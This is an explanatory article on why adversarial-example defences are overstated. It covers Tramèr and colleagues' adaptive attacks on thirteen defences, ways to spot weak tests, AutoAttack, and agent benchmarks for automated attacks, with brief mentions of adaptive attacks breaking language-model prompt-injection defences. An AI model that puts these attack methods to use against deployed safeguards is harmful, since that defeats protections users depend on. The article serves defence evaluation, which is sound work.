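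Neither check covers the stronger version of Divide-and-Conquer, so its 80.8% is the least certain of the high figures. Its extra noise may remove more of the perturbation, or it may only make the gradient harder to follow. A longer attack with more draws could distinguish between these explanations.

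## Why weak tests overstate robustness and how to recognise one

A longer or better-designed attack lowered the measured accuracy of most of the defences described so far. This can happen because any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Whether a classifier is robust on an image x depends on the worst allowed perturbation δ:

r(x) = min c(x + δ), over all allowed δ

Here c is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An attack tries only some of the allowed perturbations, so the minimum it finds cannot be lower than the minimum over all of them.

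A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. Anyone can confirm a success by running the changed image through the classifier and seeing the wrong label, but when an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the perturbation limit or the attack missed one.

### Counting image by image

Suppose a classifier labels 100 images correctly, and two attacks each fool it on 40 of them. If we test with only one of the attacks, robust accuracy appears to be 60%. But if only 20 images are fooled by both attacks, the two together fool the classifier on 40 + 40 − 20 = 60 different images, so robust accuracy is at most 40%. If the attacks have no successful images in common, it is at most 20%.

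A tester should therefore count an image as robust only if it survives every attack. Averaging the two results would give 60%, which is too high because an attacker can use whichever attack works on each image.

A second attack lowers the bound only if it succeeds where the first one failed, so a long list of similar attacks can look thorough without adding much. Tramèr and colleagues found this problem in the tests of a defence that trains several networks to disagree. Three of the attacks its developers used were close variants of PGD, so if one failed, the others were likely to fail too.

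### The thirteen defences of 2020

Tramèr and colleagues report that hardly any developers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The figures are rough and apparently based on the small groups of defences that successive attack papers examined. Three of the thirteen defences in the 2020 study still had no adaptive test.

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences accepted at leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and reported the results for all of them. The defences are not a random sample of the field, but they were not chosen for having turned out to be weak.

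The table compares the original tests with the new attacks. Figures are accuracy on CIFAR-10 unless marked otherwise, and a dash means the study gives no comparable original figure.

| Defence | How it works | Original test | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | compares logits with and without noise | 71.4% detected | 0% detected |
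| Generative classifier | scores how well each class explains the image | — | 0% |
| Sparse Fourier transform (MNIST) | keeps only the strongest frequency patterns | over 75% with 55 pixels changed | 14.8 changed pixels are enough (median) |
| New training loss | assigns the class with the nearest target vector | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | combines networks trained on different yes-or-no tasks | 57% | under 5% |
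| Diverse ensemble | trains several networks to disagree | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixed-precision ensemble | takes a vote among networks with coarse and fine weights | 13.5% at a limit of 0.1 | 1.5% at a limit of 0.031 |
| Temporal dependency (speech) | compares transcripts of part and all of a recording | — | always succeeds, with 12% more distortion |
| Mixup inference | blends the input with other images | roughly 57% | 43.9% |
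| ME-Net, with adversarial training | deletes and reconstructs pixels | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | uses one robust detector per class | 55% | 37% |
| *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | measures how hard an image is to attack | — | 0% |

The three defences that kept more than 30% accuracy all used adversarial training, but adversarial training did not protect the k-Winners-Take-All network, which was much less robust than ordinary adversarial training would have made it. The remaining accuracies are upper bounds, because Tramèr and colleagues only set out to show that the original tests were too weak and did not try to reduce every accuracy to 0%.

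By 2025, Carlini and colleagues had counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Defences for language models have had similar problems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined twelve, and *AutoPI* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeed more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the success rates originally reported for most were near zero.

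### How the original tests went wrong

The simplest mistake is to leave part of the defence out of the attack. The sparse Fourier defence rewrites an image as a sum of frequency patterns, much as JPEG does, and keeps only the strongest. Its developers attacked the classifier alone and then showed that the defence undid the attack. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the transformation and classifier together. Every step already had a usable gradient, so they only had to rewrite the code in a library that could compute it. The attack then had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, practically the same as the 15 needed without the defence.

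An attack can also maximise the wrong loss. The defence with a new training loss turns an image into a list of features and chooses the class whose target vector is nearest. Its logits are the negative distances to these vectors, typically near 0 for the chosen class and near −200 for the others. The usual loss first turns logits into probabilities, which gives each of the other classes a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the loss has no useful gradient.

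Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then used the classifier's own rule as the loss and minimised

‖ g(x′) − μₜ ‖²

where g gives the features and μₜ is the target vector of a wrong class t. They tried each wrong class in turn, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search can fail, because the image with the highest loss may not fool the defence. Using a consistent loss is useful advice, but an attack can succeed without one. For example, the mixed-precision ensemble takes a majority vote among three networks, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the networks' probabilities. This loss is inconsistent because one very confident network can dominate the average while the other two outvote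 it, but the attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

Unstable gradients made other attacks fail. In a k-Winners-Take-All network, each layer keeps its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, which makes the logits jump, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to how the logits change nearby. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image at each of 100 steps. This took two million gradients per image but reduced accuracy almost to zero.

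In the error-correcting defence, the instability came from the implementation. It passed each network's output through a squashing function, a logarithm and a softmax, and the attack then took another logarithm. Rounding errors in these steps corrupted the gradient. Removing the unnecessary steps and using the margin loss from the Carlini–Wagner attack lowered accuracy from 57% to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points, and keeping any successful adversarial example found along the way, lowered it to below 5%.

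Attacking the diverse ensemble required no new idea. Its developers had tested it using PGD with ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation limit. The table shows how its accuracy at a limit of 0.01 fell as Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack.

| Cumulative change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original attack | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
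| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Repeats of that attack | 0% |

The original settings were poor because ten steps of a tenth of the limit can move a pixel by at most the limit. PGD starts each pixel at a random point in the allowed range, so a pixel that starts near the wrong edge cannot reach the opposite one. Even if every step goes in the right direction, pixels end up, on average, only 75% of the limit away from their original values. An attack that starts from the original image can move every pixel by the full limit. This may explain why such an attack did better than PGD in the original test, a result Tramèr and colleagues considered odd.

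Many developers, including ME-Net's, also reused an attack on an earlier defence without adapting it enough. Tramèr and colleagues think earlier attack papers may have contributed to this, because they usually presented only the attack that worked, with little about how the researchers found it or which attempts had failed.

### Signs of a weak attack

Some results are impossible or very unlikely if the attack is strong, so a reader can often recognise a weak test without running any code.

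An attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the image with a different one. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 is almost as weak a restriction, because the attacker can still turn every image the same uniform grey. The classifier then gives every image the same label, which is correct for only about 10% of them if ten classes are equally common. The error-correcting defence had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at this limit. Its developers took the falling accuracy as evidence that gradient masking was not responsible for the defence's apparent robustness, but an effective attack would have reduced accuracy to about 10% or less.

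The generative classifier failed the same check on MNIST, where attacks with a distortion limit of 0.5 did not reduce its accuracy to zero. In the original test of the speech detector, even an attack with unlimited distortion sometimes failed. Tramèr and colleagues suspected an error in the attack but could not confirm it because the developers had not released the attack code.

Human perception can also be used to check a robustness claim. The sparse Fourier defence was claimed to have over 75% accuracy with 55 changed pixels, but earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels in an MNIST digit can be enough for people to read it as a different one. A defence that keeps the original label in such cases would disagree with human readers.

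A tester can also compare attacks with one another:

- A white-box attacker can ignore what he knows and run a black-box attack, so a black-box attack should not do better. If it does, the gradients are probably misleading.
- An adaptive attack should normally do much better than an oblivious one. The small difference between the two gave away the weak attack on mixup inference.
- An attack designed to minimise L2 distortion should do worse under an L-infinity limit than one designed for that limit. In the k-Winners-Take-All tests, the two often differed by only a few percentage points, which suggested that the L-infinity attacks had not worked properly.
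- PGD should give similar results with the usual loss and the margin loss. For one detector, the success rates were 8.5% and over 32%, and the cause was a missing sign function in the code.
- More steps and more random starts should eventually make little difference. If accuracy keeps falling, the attack has not yet found its best result.

Black-box comparisons are useful only if the black-box attack is a good one. The k-Winners-Take-All developers treated transfer from a separately trained copy as the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues argue that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy. Attacks that query the defended model directly are often a better check, although randomness in the defence can interfere with them.

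A tester can also check the attack itself by planting adversarial examples for it to find, as Zimmermann and colleagues did for mixup inference. If the attack misses them, the network's robustness cannot be the reason, because the examples are known to exist. Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to thirteen published defences, and the original attacks on eleven of them failed. Passing is less informative, since an attack may find the planted examples and still miss others.

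### Advice and standard tests

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner recommended that developers first run a strong attack on the undefended classifier, then attack the whole defence with full knowledge of how it works. They also warned against testing on MNIST alone and asked developers to report detection rates at a 1% false positive rate. They noted that attacking with the most obvious loss function often makes a defence look far more robust than it is, so even an attacker with full knowledge can produce a weak test.

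Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with plain gradient descent on the whole defence and making the attack more complicated only if that fails, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed. For a defence with many parts, they first look for the part that matters. The generative classifier combined four scores for each class, but only one of them differed much between classes. Attacking that score alone brought the classifier's accuracy below 5%, and a further attack also defeated the detector.

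"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (Tramèr et al., 2020) recommends putting oblivious tests in an appendix, as a basic check. It also suggests switching off parts of a defence, as it does with ME-Net, to see which ones produce the robustness.

Published code lets outsiders check a defence, and the developers of all thirteen defences in the 2020 study released theirs or provided it on request. But when Carlini and colleagues later collected a varied set of 211 defence papers with public code, they could run the code from only 46. Outdated libraries and missing instructions caused most of the failures.

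AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, removes another source of error by choosing the attack settings automatically. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and a random search that uses only the classifier's scores. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack would probably have exposed the diverse ensemble's weakness, because the main problem with its developers' tests was poor attack settings.

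AutoAttack has no loss for evading a separate detector. It also greatly overestimated the robustness of two randomised defences, Sitawarin's random transformations and DiffPure. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that an input-transformation defence is robust, unless an adaptive attack gives a similar result.

### Can a program build an adaptive attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences. This is a good reason to doubt any fixed set of attacks, but it does not rule out a program that analyses each defence and writes a new attack for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* says that people usually break image defences by writing code and then running it, so only the writing remains to be automated.

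According to Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) in *Dashed Line Defense*, another group had built a tool by 2021 that automates part of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language-model agents can do all of it. Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken if its accuracy on the agent's adversarial images is less than half its accuracy on ordinary images. A defence that classifies 80% of ordinary images correctly has to fall below 40% on the adversarial ones.

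In the first version, Carlini and colleagues split the task into four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model they tested on real research code, got this far with the 51 defences:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Run a useful one-step attack | 13 |
| Break it with PGD | 11 |

Many failures had little to do with adapting an attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version did not contain. Other failures fit the 2020 claim better and involved the problems that BPDA, EOT and a better loss are meant to solve. The models could run some defences but not make them differentiable, usually because a step had no obvious smooth version. When gradients existed but pointed in a useless direction, the models never found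 the right fix.

Results improved quickly from a low level. In the conference version, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences, while their strongest group of agents broke 37%. Newer models may do better.

The highest possible score is also probably below 100%, because even the strongest possible attack may not meet the definition of a break. Mądry's adversarially trained network, for example, classified 81.9% of ordinary images correctly and kept 45.3% accuracy under attack in one test, so an attack that measured its robustness accurately would not have halved its accuracy.

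In later work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents wrote attack algorithms that outperformed more than thirty existing ones. This weakens the general claim that a person must design each new attack, though it does not show that agents could break an unfamiliar image defence. The paper proposes automated attacks of this kind as a minimum requirement for testing defences.

### Attackers who do not know the defence

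All of this assumes an attacker who knows the defence, often down to its parameters. Many real attackers know much less. Morimoto and colleagues point out that many companies offer their models as online services and keep the code and architecture secret, so an attacker must rely on the model's outputs. Such an attacker may never learn that a defence is in place, so a defence that stops only oblivious attacks could still be useful.

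Attackers can adapt without seeing inside the model, however. Fu and colleagues tested a defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers, which alters the class scores that a service returns but never the label. Query attacks make small changes to an image and keep those that reduce the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. In its simplest form, the defence reports a false lead:

reported lead = 2τ · ⌊L/τ⌋ + τ − L

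Here L is the true lead, τ is the length of an interval and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 6, if an attacker reduces the true lead from 5 to 2, the lead the service reports rises from 1 to 4, so his progress looks like a setback. He can defeat this version by preferring changes that raise the reported lead.

The developers therefore made a version in which the reported lead sometimes rises and sometimes falls with the true one. Fu and colleagues attacked it by alternately reducing and increasing the reported lead, switching each time progress stopped. This lowered accuracy on ImageNet to 41.5%, compared with 61.7% under the standard attack. The attacker did not need gradients or parameters, but did need to suspect that the scores might be misleading.

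The remaining 41.5% may reflect real protection against an attacker with a limited number of queries, but it is not robust accuracy in the usual sense. The defence only makes adversarial examples harder to find. It never changes a predicted label, so every adversarial example for the undefended classifier also works on the defended one, and their worst-case accuracy is the same.

An attacker may also get past a defence without knowing about it, as happened with feature squeezing. The generative classifier misclassified unaltered MNIST digits in 5% to 10% of attempts because of its randomness. Someone who submitted the same digit 20 times would have a 64% to 88% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

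Making attacks harder can still be worthwhile if the increase in difficulty is large enough. The extra class for adversarial digits raised the necessary distortion too little to matter. Extra computation is also a weak obstacle for an attacker with a copy of the model. In the first *AutoAdvExBench* tests, using language models to attack the defences cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, including failed attempts.

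Limits on queries to an online service are a stronger obstacle. A developer who relies on such a limit should state how many queries the attacker may make and test an attack that adapts within that number. Fu and colleagues ran adaptive tests on their own defence, which makes the reported lead jump between two levels so that the attacker cannot tell whether a change helped. They report that it kept its accuracy better than earlier defences, but they designed the attacks themselves. Their defence also leaves every label unchanged, so it gives no protection against an attacker who uses only the labels.
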